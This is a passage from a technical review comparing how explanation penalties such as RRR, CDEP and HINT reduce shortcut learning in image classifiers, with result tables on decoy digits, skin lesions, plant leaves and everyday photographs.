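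On the coloured digits, the network trained with RRR scored 0.2%, which means it still sorted almost entirely by colour. The 10.0% for expected gradients is not a real improvement, because the network reached that score only when the penalty was strong enough to make it give the same answer for every picture. Rieger and colleagues also tried penalising differences in importance between the red, green and blue channels, as the developers of expected gradients had recommended to them, but this did no better.

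CDEP's 31.0% is therefore the only score in that row that shows any use of shape. It is still weak, at less than half the score that the prompt-based method of Yang and colleagues reached in 2025. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the pictures to grey would solve the problem, but they used the task to measure how far a penalty can move a network away from colour.

### Six methods on the same network

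The 2022 study by Friedrich and colleagues is the broadest comparison of the older methods. It covers RRR, RBR, CDEP, the Grad-CAM penalty, HINT and counterexamples, a method that adds a copy of each training picture with the marked pixels randomised. All six used the same small network, with two convolutional layers of 20 and 50 channels, each followed by a ReLU and max-pooling, and then two fully connected layers. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), with a mask for every picture and the penalty active from the start. The masks marked the square for every method except HINT, which received masks of the digit or garment. Each score is the average of five runs.

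| Training | Digits, training % | Digits, test % | Clothing, training % | Clothing, test % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pictures without squares | 99.8 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.7 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| Unpenalised | 99.9 | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 99.5 | 58.3 ± 2.5 |
| RRR | 99.9 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.7 | 89.4 ± 0.4 |
| RBR | 100 | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 96.6 | 87.6 ± 0.8 |
| Counterexamples | 99.9 | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 99.1 | 87.7 ± 0.8 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 99.7 | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 90.2 | 78.6 ± 4.0 |
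| CDEP | 99.3 | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 89.8 | 76.7 ± 3.5 |
| HINT | 97.6 | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 99.0 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |

On digits, the accuracies of all six methods are within 2.5 points of each other, and a network trained without the decoy squares reaches 98.8%, so there was almost no room for improvement. On clothing images, the accuracies span 31 points. RRR, RBR and counterexamples come within two points of the network trained without decoys. The Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP recover about two thirds of the lost accuracy, and HINT recovers none of it.

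The gap between training and test scores helps to explain the failures. On the clothing images, the clean network scores 9.6 points lower in testing than in training, which is ordinary overfitting. The gap for RRR is 9.3 points, so there is no sign that the network still uses the square. The gap for HINT is 40.8 points, almost the same as for the unpenalised network (41.2), so HINT evidently did not reduce the network's use of the shortcut.

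The networks trained with the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP, by contrast, classify only about 90% of the clothing in their training pictures correctly, although the squares alone would be enough to get every one right. The Grad-CAM network trails the clean network by 10.5 points, of which 8.5 are already missing in training, and the CDEP network trails it by 12.4, of which 8.9 are. These penalties seem to have suppressed useful evidence along with the square. The networks may also still rely partly on the square, since networks that fit their training data badly usually overfit less, which makes overfitting a less likely explanation for the remaining points.

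The Grad-CAM penalty probably does worse on clothing than on digits because its map is coarse. Each cell of this network's last convolutional layer depends on a quarter of the picture. Suppressing a corner cell loses little in a digit picture, where the corners are mostly empty, but a coat or a bag often fills the frame. Coarseness can't explain CDEP's results on clothing, because CDEP scores exactly the masked pixels. Another weakness of CDEP's results is that it improved accuracy on digits almost as much when the masks marked an arbitrary region.

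These are accuracy scores only. The wrong-reason scores from the same study put the methods in a somewhat different order.

### Half masks and fewer masks

Friedrich and colleagues also trained with masks that covered only half of the correct region, to imitate careless annotation. The table gives the gain over the unpenalised network in percentage points.

| Method | Digits, whole mask | Digits, half mask | Clothing, whole mask | Clothing, half mask |
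|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 19.9 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 24.2 |
| RBR | 20.2 | 17.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |
| Counterexamples | 20.0 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 18.5 | 9.5 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| CDEP | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| HINT | 17.7 | 17.7 | −0.1 | 21.0 |

They conclude that half masks work nearly as well as whole ones. On digits, that is true for RRR, CDEP and HINT, and roughly true for RBR. But on clothing, RRR does 7 points worse with half masks than with whole ones, and RBR does 13 points worse.

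A half mask probably works because convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position. A penalty that weakens a filter's response to the marked half of the square also weakens its response to the unmarked half, which has the same shade and would otherwise do equally well as a shortcut. The counterexamples method doesn't benefit from this, because its corrected pictures still contain half a square of the telltale shade and the original pictures stay in the training set.

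HINT's result on clothing is hard to explain. Marking the whole garment gained nothing, while marking half of it gained 21 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 in both cases. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that whole masks failed because the reward strategy is too weak to overcome the shortcut, but a weak strategy should not improve with less information. The search chose a penalty weight for HINT of 1,000 on digits and only 0.1 on clothing, so with whole masks it found no setting that helped, and a weight near zero does the least harm. HINT's last place on clothing may therefore reflect unstable training more than a weakness of rewards in general.

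Another experiment supplied correct masks, but for only some of the training pictures. Every method's accuracy rose with the number of masks. RRR needed only a few dozen to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

### Switching the penalty on after 50 epochs

People usually discover a shortcut after training, and retraining a large network from scratch can take too much compute. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained an unpenalised network for 50 epochs, until it relied heavily on the squares, then switched on each method and continued training.

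RRR, the Grad-CAM penalty, HINT and counterexamples recovered the test accuracy. CDEP and RBR did not, and one of the curves fell to the level of guessing. When RRR's penalty term was switched on, it jumped, and accuracy dropped before rising sharply.

The jump occurs because a network that has spent 50 epochs learning the shade has large gradients at the squares, so the new term starts out far larger than the classification loss, which by then is close to zero. A penalty that is active from the start keeps those gradients from growing. The weights for RBR and CDEP were 100,000 and 1,000,000 because their explanation terms are tiny at the start of ordinary training. The same weights may be far too large for a network that already depends on the square. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that more tuning would help RRR and RBR. Because the experiment reused settings from the standard runs, it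 shows that CDEP and RBR are fragile in this situation but does not rule out that they could work with other settings.

### Why CDEP falls to 14.5% in a later study

In 2023, Heo and colleagues reported an accuracy of 14.5% for CDEP on "Decoy-MNIST", compared with 15.1% for the unpenalised network. With three runs each and standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.3, the two scores are indistinguishable. Rieger and colleagues had reported 97.2% for the same method on a similarly named data set.

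Heo and colleagues used a different data set, in which half of each picture is a decoy that reveals the label and the other half shows the digit. The halves swap places at random, so the network can't ignore one side. In the validation and test pictures, the decoy matches a different label chosen at random. Heo and colleagues explain in an appendix that every method had done equally well on the original squares, so they made the task harder, and they attribute the discrepancy to the much larger shortcut.

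The next table gives their results. PGD-Ex searches for the change to the masked pixels that most increases the loss, and trains the network to classify correctly despite it. IBP-Ex replaces the search with a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | Average accuracy, % | Accuracy on the worst digit, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 26.7 | 17.6 |
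| RRR | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| PGD-Ex + integrated gradients | 80.5 | 62.1 |
| PGD-Ex + CDEP | 84.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex + RRR | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| IBP-Ex + RRR | 96.9 | 95.0 |

The linear model used earlier for RRR shows how the number of marked pixels can matter. Suppose *D* pixels each carry a perfect copy of the shortcut, and *B* is their total weight. RRR squares the weight of each pixel separately, so the cheapest arrangement is to spread *B* evenly, and the penalty is then only λ*B*²/*D*. With the same noise in the shape as before, the best solution has

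$$
\frac{B}{a}=\frac{0.1\,D}{\lambda}
$$

where *a* is the weight on the shape. At λ = 10, a single shortcut pixel gets 0.01 times the weight of the shape. Sixteen pixels together get 0.16 times the weight, and 392 pixels, half of a 28 by 28 picture, get 3.9 times. The penalty that nearly removes a small square leaves a large decoy in control. Heo and colleagues prove a similar dilution for training with random noise in the masked pixels.

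But the same calculation doesn't explain why CDEP did worse than RRR. CDEP scores the marked region as one group, and in a linear model that group's score depends on the total weight *B*, not on how many pixels share it. Volume alone should therefore hurt RRR more than CDEP. A linear model leaves out a great deal, so this doesn't refute the explanation in the appendix, but it suggests that something else contributed.

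Tuning is one possible explanation. Heo and colleagues tried four values of the penalty weight λ for CDEP, from 1 to 1,000. Rieger and colleagues had searched up to 10,000, and the best value Friedrich and colleagues found was 1,000,000, the top of their range. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the scale of λ depends on the details of each program. RRR also had an advantage in the search, because Heo and colleagues tuned its weight decay as well, over four values, while CDEP kept the weight decay that suited the unpenalised network. According to Heo and colleagues' own theory, RRR needs strong smoothing to work, and nobody has checked whether CDEP would have benefited too.

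Adding CDEP's term to PGD-Ex raised accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%, more than adding integrated gradients did. This is further evidence that the term has an effect on these digits.

RRR's 72.5% in the main table is uncertain as well. In an appendix table that tests six values of λ, RRR's accuracy ranges only from 39.2% to 64.1%, perhaps because the weight decay was different. The row with 64.1% has the same average accuracy, worst-digit accuracy (28.1%) and standard deviations as the row for group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues that trains for the worst group and uses no masks. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

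Heo and colleagues also tried a small vision transformer with a penalty on its attention map. The model reached 19.0% with the penalty and 10.0% without it, and the worst digit stayed at 8.1%.

### How each study chose the penalty weight

| Study | Network | Unpenalised accuracy, % | How it chose λ | Range of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, 2017 | Fully connected, 50 and 30 units | 55 | By balancing the two loss terms | 1,000 in most experiments |
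| Rieger and colleagues, 2020 | Two convolutional layers, 20 and 50 channels | 60.1 | Validation set | 0.1 to 10,000 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, 2022 | Two convolutional layers, 20 and 50 channels | 78.9 | Best test accuracy | 0.01 to 1,000,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Two convolutional layers | 81.9 | Validation pictures with a shuffled shortcut | Not comparable |
| Heo and colleagues, 2023 (half-picture decoy) | Fully connected, 512 units per layer | 15.1 | Validation pictures with a scrambled decoy | 1 to 1,000 |

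An ordinary validation set is a poor guide to choosing λ. If its pictures contain the same telltale squares as the training pictures, a network that relies on the squares classifies nearly all of them correctly, so the search will tend to pick a penalty that is too weak. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising λ until the explanation term is about as large as the classification loss. In their test on decoy digits, test accuracy also peaked at this point, and setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

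That rule needs no scrambled pictures, so it is the only one in the table that researchers could always apply to data with a natural shortcut. Heo et al. and Zhang et al. could scramble their validation pictures because they had created the shortcut themselves. Rieger et al. used a validation set but did not say whether its squares still matched the labels.

Friedrich and colleagues chose the weight with the highest accuracy on the test set. Their scores are therefore the best that each method could reach with information a real user wouldn't have. Dembinsky and colleagues also selected λ on the decorrelated test pictures of their 2026 clothing benchmark.

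Choosing λ on the test set favours the methods that are most sensitive to it. RRR was the least sensitive of the five penalties and rewards, and counterexamples has no λ, so neither gained much. The Grad-CAM penalty, CDEP and HINT had the same advantage and still finished last on clothing. A fairer procedure would probably have widened the gap between them and RRR and counterexamples.

### Baselines that differ by 19 points

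Without a penalty, the network of Rieger and colleagues scores 60.1% on DecoyMNIST and that of Friedrich and colleagues scores 78.9%. Both have the same convolutional layers, so the architecture can't explain much of the gap. The remaining possible explanations are training details, such as the number of epochs, the batch size and the weight decay, which Rieger and colleagues set to 0.001. Their accuracy without a penalty also varied by 5 points from run to run.

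Gains over the baseline are a bad way to compare studies, because a penalty that works takes the network to roughly the accuracy it would have had without the squares, whatever the unpenalised network's accuracy. CDEP reached 97.2% in one study and 97.1% in the other, and RRR reached 99.0% and 98.8%. CDEP's gains were 37 and 18 points, which on their own would look like a failure to reproduce the result.

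### Which rankings survive

On pictures with squares or half-picture decoys, RRR beat CDEP in all three studies that tested both. The margin was 1.8 points for Rieger and colleagues, who developed CDEP and had no reason to favour RRR. It was 1.7 points on digits and 12.7 on clothing for Friedrich and colleagues, and 58 points on the half-picture decoys, though this last margin is partly due to unequal tuning. CDEP beat RRR on the coloured digits, because RRR cannot penalise colour without also penalising shape. CDEP also won on the skin lesions of Rieger and colleagues, even though the shortcut there was a coloured patch that a mask could mark.

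Neither RRR nor RBR consistently does better than the other. In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, RBR was ahead of RRR by 0.3 points on digits but behind by 1.8 on clothing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, RBR was behind by 0.5 points on digits. The gaps on digits are too small to justify choosing one method over the other.

The rankings of the Grad-CAM penalty and HINT depend on a single study and on versions of both methods that differ from the original formulas. On clothing, the Grad-CAM penalty's 1.9-point lead over CDEP is well within the variation between runs. HINT's last-place ranking depends on whether its masks covered the whole garment or half of it.

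Newer methods have overtaken RRR on the digits. A 2023 study raised accuracy on the half-picture decoys from 72.5% to 96.9% by combining RRR with robust training. In 2025, the R4 method of Ghitu and colleagues also beat RRR on the worst digit. Neither of these studies nor Zhang and colleagues used clothing images with squares, so the wide spread of results on clothing comes from one small network and five runs per method.

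## Results on skin lesions, plant leaves and photographs

Researchers can shuffle the shade of a decoy square because they added it themselves, but in real photographs the shortcut comes with the data, and the images that would expose it may not exist. Three studies tested explanation penalties on the same collection of skin lesions and reached different conclusions, in large part because they measured different things. Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP helped a little and RRR did harm. Friedrich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from any method, while Heo and colleagues found that both penalties improved performance on the worst-performing group.

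### Lesions with and without coloured patches

The photographs come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive. Rieger and colleagues kept the 21,654 pictures with a definite diagnosis, based on a tissue examination or expert consensus, and excluded 2,247 others. Of these 21,654 pictures, 19,372 show benign lesions and 2,282 show malignant ones. The coloured patches, which they also call band-aids, appear in about half of the benign pictures and none of the malignant ones.

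A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and picking out those far from skin tone. It used SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so a patch usually forms its own segment. One patch may stand out by its hue and another by its saturation, so the researchers applied the filter repeatedly. Friedrich and colleagues note that the collection contains only Europeans with lighter skin. On darker skin, the same rule would probably mark healthy skin as well.

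A classifier that called every lesion benign would be right on 89.5% of these images. Without the patched images, about 9,700 benign and 2,282 malignant ones remain, and that share falls to 81%. Both percentages should hold roughly for any random test split.

The patches also affect how a network classifies pictures that have none. Among the unpatched pictures 19% are malignant, compared with 10.5% overall, so a network that has learned to detect patches can treat their absence as evidence of cancer. Rieger and colleagues strengthened this effect by weighting the two classes equally during training. With equal weights, the odds for an unpatched lesion start at two to one in favour of cancer, whereas a network that ignored patches would start from even odds. The likely mistake is to classify an unpatched benign lesion as malignant.

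The more dangerous mistake would be to call a cancer benign because of a patch beside it. None of the three studies could test for this, because the collection contains no cancers with patches.

### Three studies, three measures

| | Rieger and colleagues, 2020 | Friedrich and colleagues, 2022 | Heo and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pretrained VGG16, only the fully connected layers trained | Pretrained VGG16 | Small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers |
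| Measure | AUC on unpatched pictures | Accuracy on unpatched pictures | Worst-group accuracy |
| Score for always answering "benign" | 0.5 | About 81% | 0% |
| Unpenalised | 0.87 | 88.4% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 0.75 | 88.1% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 87.9% | 60.9% |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. It depends only on how the network ranks the pictures, so unlike the other two measures, it doesn't require a cut-off between "benign" and "malignant".

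### Why AUC hardly reacts to the patches

Rieger and colleagues also trained an unpenalised network after dropping every patched picture from the training data. The table gives their results as AUC and F1, the F-score for finding cancers.

| Training | AUC, unpatched pictures | AUC, all pictures | F1, unpatched pictures | F1, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
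| Unpenalised, patched pictures dropped | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

CDEP's gain of 0.02 in AUC over three runs is small but probably real, since the standard deviation was below 0.006. Dropping the patched pictures from training gave half that gain with no penalty, even though it discarded about 45% of the collection. A network that never sees a patch in training cannot learn to rely on one, so its score is a rough estimate of what a perfect remedy could achieve. By that estimate, the patches lowered the unpenalised network's AUC by only 0.01.

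This is partly because AUC depends only on how the network ranks the pictures. Suppose a network adds a fixed amount to its "benign" score whenever a picture contains a patch. In a test set without patches it never adds that amount, so the ranking is the same however large the amount is. The AUC on unpatched pictures can fall only if relying on the patch has also kept the network from learning about lesions.

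The patched benign lesions also seem easy to tell from cancers. The AUC over all pictures is a weighted average of the AUCs for cancers against unpatched and against patched benign lesions. Half of the benign pictures are patched, so the unpenalised network's AUC against patched lesions must be about 2 × 0.93 − 0.87 = 0.99. The same calculation gives about 0.98 for the network that never saw a patch in training and so could not have learned that patches indicate benign lesions.

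Heo and colleagues suggest that this is because lesions in the patched pictures consistently appear at a smaller scale, which could make them easier to classify without using the patch. If so, high accuracy on patched pictures is poor evidence that a network relies on the patches.

### No gain in accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues built two test sets that contain the same malignant pictures. The benign lesions have patches in one set but not in the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

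| Training | With patched benign lesions | With unpatched benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 94.2 | 88.1 |
| RBR | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 92.3 | 88.4 |
| CDEP | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 92.8 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 92.6 | 87.5 |

Every method except RBR scores within a point of the unpenalised network on unpatched lesions, and the standard deviation between runs is about 0.5. Friedrich and colleagues take the higher scores in the left-hand column as a sign that the networks still partly use the patches. The calculation from Rieger and colleagues' AUC figures weakens that interpretation, because a network that did not use the patches would probably show a similar gap.

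The cancers are the same in both test sets, so the whole gap between them comes from benign lesions, which make up about 81% of each set. The unpenalised network's gap of 4.6 points means that it classified patched benign lesions correctly about 5.7 points more often than unpatched ones. This difference was almost the same with CDEP, at 5.4 points, and larger with RRR, at 7.5 points.

RBR widened the difference to about 17.5 points, so it must have misclassified at least 17% of the unpatched benign lesions as cancer, even if it classified every patched one correctly. It also reached only 92.6% on its training pictures, with a standard deviation of 5.3. This looks more like unstable training than a correction.

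The other six networks classified all their training pictures correctly, so they had memorised the unpatched benign lesions as well as the patched ones. The 12 points they lost between training and the unpatched test are largely due to ordinary overfitting, which a penalty on the patches doesn't address.

Friedrich and colleagues found that the penalties changed the networks' heat maps on these photographs, and they consider the methods useful for that reason. They published penalty weights only for the digits and the clothing.

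### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

Heo and colleagues used the data and masks released by Rieger and colleagues, and reported accuracy separately for each of the three groups in the data. The upper half of the table gives these accuracies in per cent. The lower half converts them to the measures used in other studies, assuming that half of the benign test pictures have patches and that the class proportions match those of the whole collection.

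| | Unpenalised | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 55.9 | 67.1 | 72.1 |
| Benign, patch | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Malignant | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| Worst group, averaged over runs | 55.9 | 60.2 | 60.9 |
| *Calculated:* accuracy, all pictures | 76.6 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| *Calculated:* accuracy, unpatched pictures | 60.4 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| *Calculated:* average of benign and malignant accuracy, all pictures | 77.9 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
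| *Calculated:* average of benign and malignant accuracy, unpatched pictures | 67.8 | 65.2 | 67.2 |

On the same test pictures, CDEP gains 10 points, gains 5, loses 4 or barely changes the score, depending on the row. It does better on plain accuracy because benign lesions are far more common than cancers. All three networks would still score lower on that measure than a program that always answered "benign".

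The last row is the closest to Rieger and colleagues' AUC on unpatched pictures, since it gives both diagnoses equal weight and leaves the patches out. It shows no improvement from either penalty. The penalties mainly changed the balance between the two kinds of error. The unpenalised network classified unpatched lesions as malignant too often, as expected from the two-to-one odds. With either penalty, it did so less often but missed more real cancers.

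The unpenalised network missed about 20 of every 100 cancers, compared with 37 for the network trained with RRR and 38 for the one trained with CDEP. Worst-group accuracy weights missed cancers and false alarms equally, but in a clinic a missed cancer is worse, so a doctor might well prefer the unpenalised network at its original cut-off. Choosing a separate cut-off for each network would allow a fairer comparison, but Heo and colleagues report results at only one cut-off.

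The worst group also changed, from the unpatched benign lesions for the unpenalised network to, usually, the cancers with either penalty. The reported worst-group score for RRR is 60.2%, which is below the lowest group average in the table (63.2%) because Heo and colleagues took the worst group in each run before averaging. Some runs were evidently worse on cancers and others on unpatched lesions.

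The published average accuracies are hard to use for comparing the two penalties. They are 77.3% for the unpenalised network, 76.4% for RRR and 73.4% for CDEP. The first two match a plain average over the three groups. The same calculation gives 77.7% for CDEP, so either its average or its group figures seem to have been calculated differently.

For comparison, RRR combined with PGD-Ex, which trains the network on worst-case changes to the masked pixels, reached 69.6% on unpatched benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers. Its average over these two groups, 70.0%, is only about two points above the unpenalised network's. Group DRO, which requires only a label for whether a picture has a patch and not the patch's location, reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%, slightly below the two penalties. RRR improved worst-group accuracy more in Ghitu and colleagues' comparison, by about 11 points.

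### Pretraining, frozen layers and RRR's learning rate

The shortcut affected the two studies to different degrees because their networks differed. Rieger and colleagues used VGG16, which had already learned to recognise textures, edges and shapes from a large collection of everyday photographs. They kept those features frozen, so the network could use them as well as the patch from the start. Heo and colleagues' small network apparently had to learn everything from the lesion photographs. A patch of bright colour is much easier to learn than the texture of a melanoma, and the network's accuracy was 41 points higher on patched benign lesions than on unpatched ones. Heo and colleagues name the architecture and the measure as likely reasons why CDEP did worse than Rieger and colleagues had found.

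A more specific explanation for RRR's AUC of 0.75 is its memory use. RRR needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train it on batches of 16 pictures. At that batch size a higher learning rate made the loss overflow, so they set the rate to 0.00001, a thousandth of the 0.01 they used for their other lesion networks. They say these limits also ruled out a wide search over the settings.

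They conclude that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. But a network trained at a thousandth of the usual learning rate may not have learned enough, and they give no result for an unpenalised network with the same settings. Later results also count against their conclusion. Friedrich and colleagues also trained RRR with batches of 16, but with a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001, and the network was as accurate as the unpenalised one. In the study by Heo and colleagues, RRR and CDEP were less than a point apart in the worst group.

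The lesion photographs therefore don't establish that CDEP is better than RRR, because the only study in which CDEP clearly outperformed RRR was also the only one that could not tune it.

### Rulers and dark corners

Rulers are another shortcut in these photographs, besides the patches. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous, to record its size. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found some kind of ruler in 13% of the malignant pictures and 5% of the benign ones. By those figures, about 23% of the pictures with a ruler show a cancer, more than twice the overall share. Both the unpenalised network and the one trained with CDEP learned to use the rulers.

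Friedrich and colleagues inspected heat maps of a network trained with RRR and found another possible shortcut, the dark corners of some photographs. They then left the skin lesion images out of their remaining experiments.

The masks covered neither feature, and leaving patched pictures out of the test set doesn't remove either. A penalty that made a network rely on rulers instead of patches could therefore appear to work. Heo and colleagues similarly point out that the masks mark only the patches and so do not specify all the spurious correlations in the data.

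### Diseased leaves on nutrient gel

The plant data come from Schramowski and colleagues' 2020 study of sugar beet leaves. About half of the leaves have Cercospora leaf spot, which causes black spots. Networks that relied on the nutrient gel under the leaves did badly outside the laboratory. In these images the mask marks the background, a much larger area than a patch or a decoy square.

Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they took ordinary test pictures and replaced every background pixel with the average colour of all pixels in the training pictures. They chose the average because an unusual colour might itself disturb the network. In the table, the accuracy on the better class can be calculated from the other two columns, because the average accuracy gives both classes equal weight.

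| Training | Average accuracy, % | Worse class, % | Better class, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 71.3 | 54.8 | 87.8 |
| RRR | 72.4 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CDEP | 67.9 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Group DRO | 74.2 | 58.0 | 90.4 |
| PGD-Ex | 79.8 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| IBP-Ex + RRR | 81.7 | 80.1 | 83.3 |

RRR raised accuracy on the worse class by 13 points but average accuracy by only one. A network that relied on the background tends to favour one of the two answers when the background disappears. RRR largely removed this bias without making the network much better at recognising the disease, much as it shifted the balance of errors on the lesions. Training on perturbed backgrounds removed the bias and also raised average accuracy by eight points or more.

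Heo and colleagues point out that any method that makes the network rely less on the background should do well on this test. CDEP did slightly worse than training without a penalty, as it did on their half-picture decoys, where the mask also covers a large area.

In an earlier test on the same kind of leaf data, Shao and colleagues scrambled the background pixels instead, and their unpenalised network did no better than guessing. Scrambled pixels may reduce a network's accuracy more than a plain background does, so the test pictures probably explain part of the difference between the studies. RRR improved average accuracy only slightly in both.

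### Everyday photographs

Salient ImageNet contains 52,521 everyday photographs in 232 classes, with masks for both the relevant and irrelevant regions. Its makers used maps of neuron activity to produce the masks, and people judged which regions were irrelevant to each class. Heo and colleagues selected six classes with about 600 pictures, where each class had at least one known shortcut, and started from a pretrained ResNet-18.

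| Training | Accuracy, % | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 96.4 | 47.9 |
| RRR | 88.3 | 52.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 93.8 | 58.7 |
| PGD-Ex + RRR | 94.6 | 65.0 |

RRR improved relative core sensitivity, where higher means less reliance on irrelevant regions, by 4.6 points, but the share of misclassified pictures rose from 3.6% to 11.7%. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because these test pictures still contain the shortcuts and a network that ignores them loses a useful cue. This cannot explain all of RRR's loss, since PGD-Ex reduced reliance on irrelevant regions further and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy.

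The loss fits the over-smoothing that Heo and colleagues describe in their theory. They did not test CDEP on these photographs. Ghitu and colleagues found a similarly small improvement for RRR two years later.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues retested only one of the older penalties, RRR. Two medical and photographic benchmarks from 2026 compare other remedies for shortcuts and cite penalties on pixel explanations only as related work.

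Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) does include a close relative of RRR, the RR-ClArC penalty on activation directions. It suits shortcuts that no mask could mark, such as the staining colour of a tissue sample or the size of an ovarian follicle. Its formula is

$$
L_{\mathrm{RR}}=\big(\nabla_a\,[\,m\cdot f(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2
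$$

Here *a* is the activations of one layer, *v* is the shortcut's direction in them, and *f*(*a*) is the vector of class scores that the later layers compute from *a*. The vector *m* gives each class a weight, and a weight of zero switches the correction off for that class. Someone has to label which pictures contain the shortcut. One way to find *v* is to take pictures of a single class and subtract the average activations without the shortcut from the average activations with it. For example, if *v* is (0, 1) and the later layers have a slope of (3, 1) with respect to two activations, the penalty is 1. If the second number in the slope were 0, there would be no penalty, however strongly the network used the first activation.

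Delzer and Bender applied every remedy to the same biased ResNet-18. For most data sets they used 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation. One version of each set is structured like the lesion data. The shortcut appears in half of the pictures in one class and 2% of those in the other, whereas in the lesion data it never appears in the malignant class. The test sets contain enough pictures from the second class that contain the shortcut to measure accuracy on them.

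The table gives results for these versions and for the follicles, which the researchers did not modify. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then the worst-group accuracy, in per cent. CFKD generates altered copies of the training images that change the network's prediction, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and adds the copies whose class has not changed to the training set.

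| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, opacity of a watermark | 59.4 / 1.0 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair, gender | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Breast cancer metastases, staining colour | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 / 48.1 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

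RR-ClArC works very well on the watermark. On the tissue samples, it raised the worst group's score by 13 points but slightly lowered the average. The other explanation-based method, CFKD, also failed there, while Group DRO succeeded. These results were obtained with the shortcut labelled correctly in every picture. With labels from SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps and leaves a person to identify the clusters, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, below the uncorrected network. SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. The coloured patches on the lesion photographs are unusually easy to mark automatically.

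The study also shows that tuning is unreliable when the rare combination has very few examples. The validation sets of the smaller data sets contain only two pictures from each minority group. Classifying one more of them correctly raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5, so the choice of penalty weight can depend on chance. Earlier studies often had hundreds of such pictures. The lesion collection contains no patched cancers, so even a very large validation set could not show whether a given λ keeps the network from misclassifying them.

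Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that separate the shortcut from the diagnosis inside the network. The network splits its internal description of a picture into two parts, *z*₁ for the diagnosis and *z*₂ for the shortcut, and a separate classifier reads each part. Training then minimises

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)
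$$

where *D* measures the statistical dependence between the parts. The objective has the same form as an explanation penalty, with a measure of dependence in the place of the explanation, and it needs a label for the shortcut instead of a mask. The study tried distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information for *D*, both of which are zero only when the parts are independent. It also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of the two parts. That is a weaker requirement, because two identical copies have the same distribution and are completely dependent.

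The data were handwritten digits, about 100,000 chest radiographs and about 60,000 retinal scans. On the radiographs, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex, which again has no region to mask. The best results came from using this separation with rebalancing, which shows the rarer combinations of diagnosis and shortcut more often during training. Using both beat rebalancing alone and needed a similar amount of computation.

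Rebalancing could even out the three groups in the lesion data, but it cannot add pictures of cancers with patches, because the data contain none to repeat. CFKD generates new pictures, so it can in principle fill an empty group. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which CFKD reduced a network's bias even when the shortcut matched the label in every training picture.

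## Training time, memory and tuning

A penalty makes each training step slower and can need much more memory. Searching for a λ that works also multiplies the number of training runs. On the skin lesions, memory limits kept Rieger and colleagues from tuning RRR properly, which may explain its poor score there.

### Differentiating through a gradient

In an ordinary training step, the forward pass computes each layer's output from the previous one and stores these activations in memory. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse, using the stored activations to compute how the loss depends on each weight. RRR needs another pass to differentiate the slopes in its penalty.

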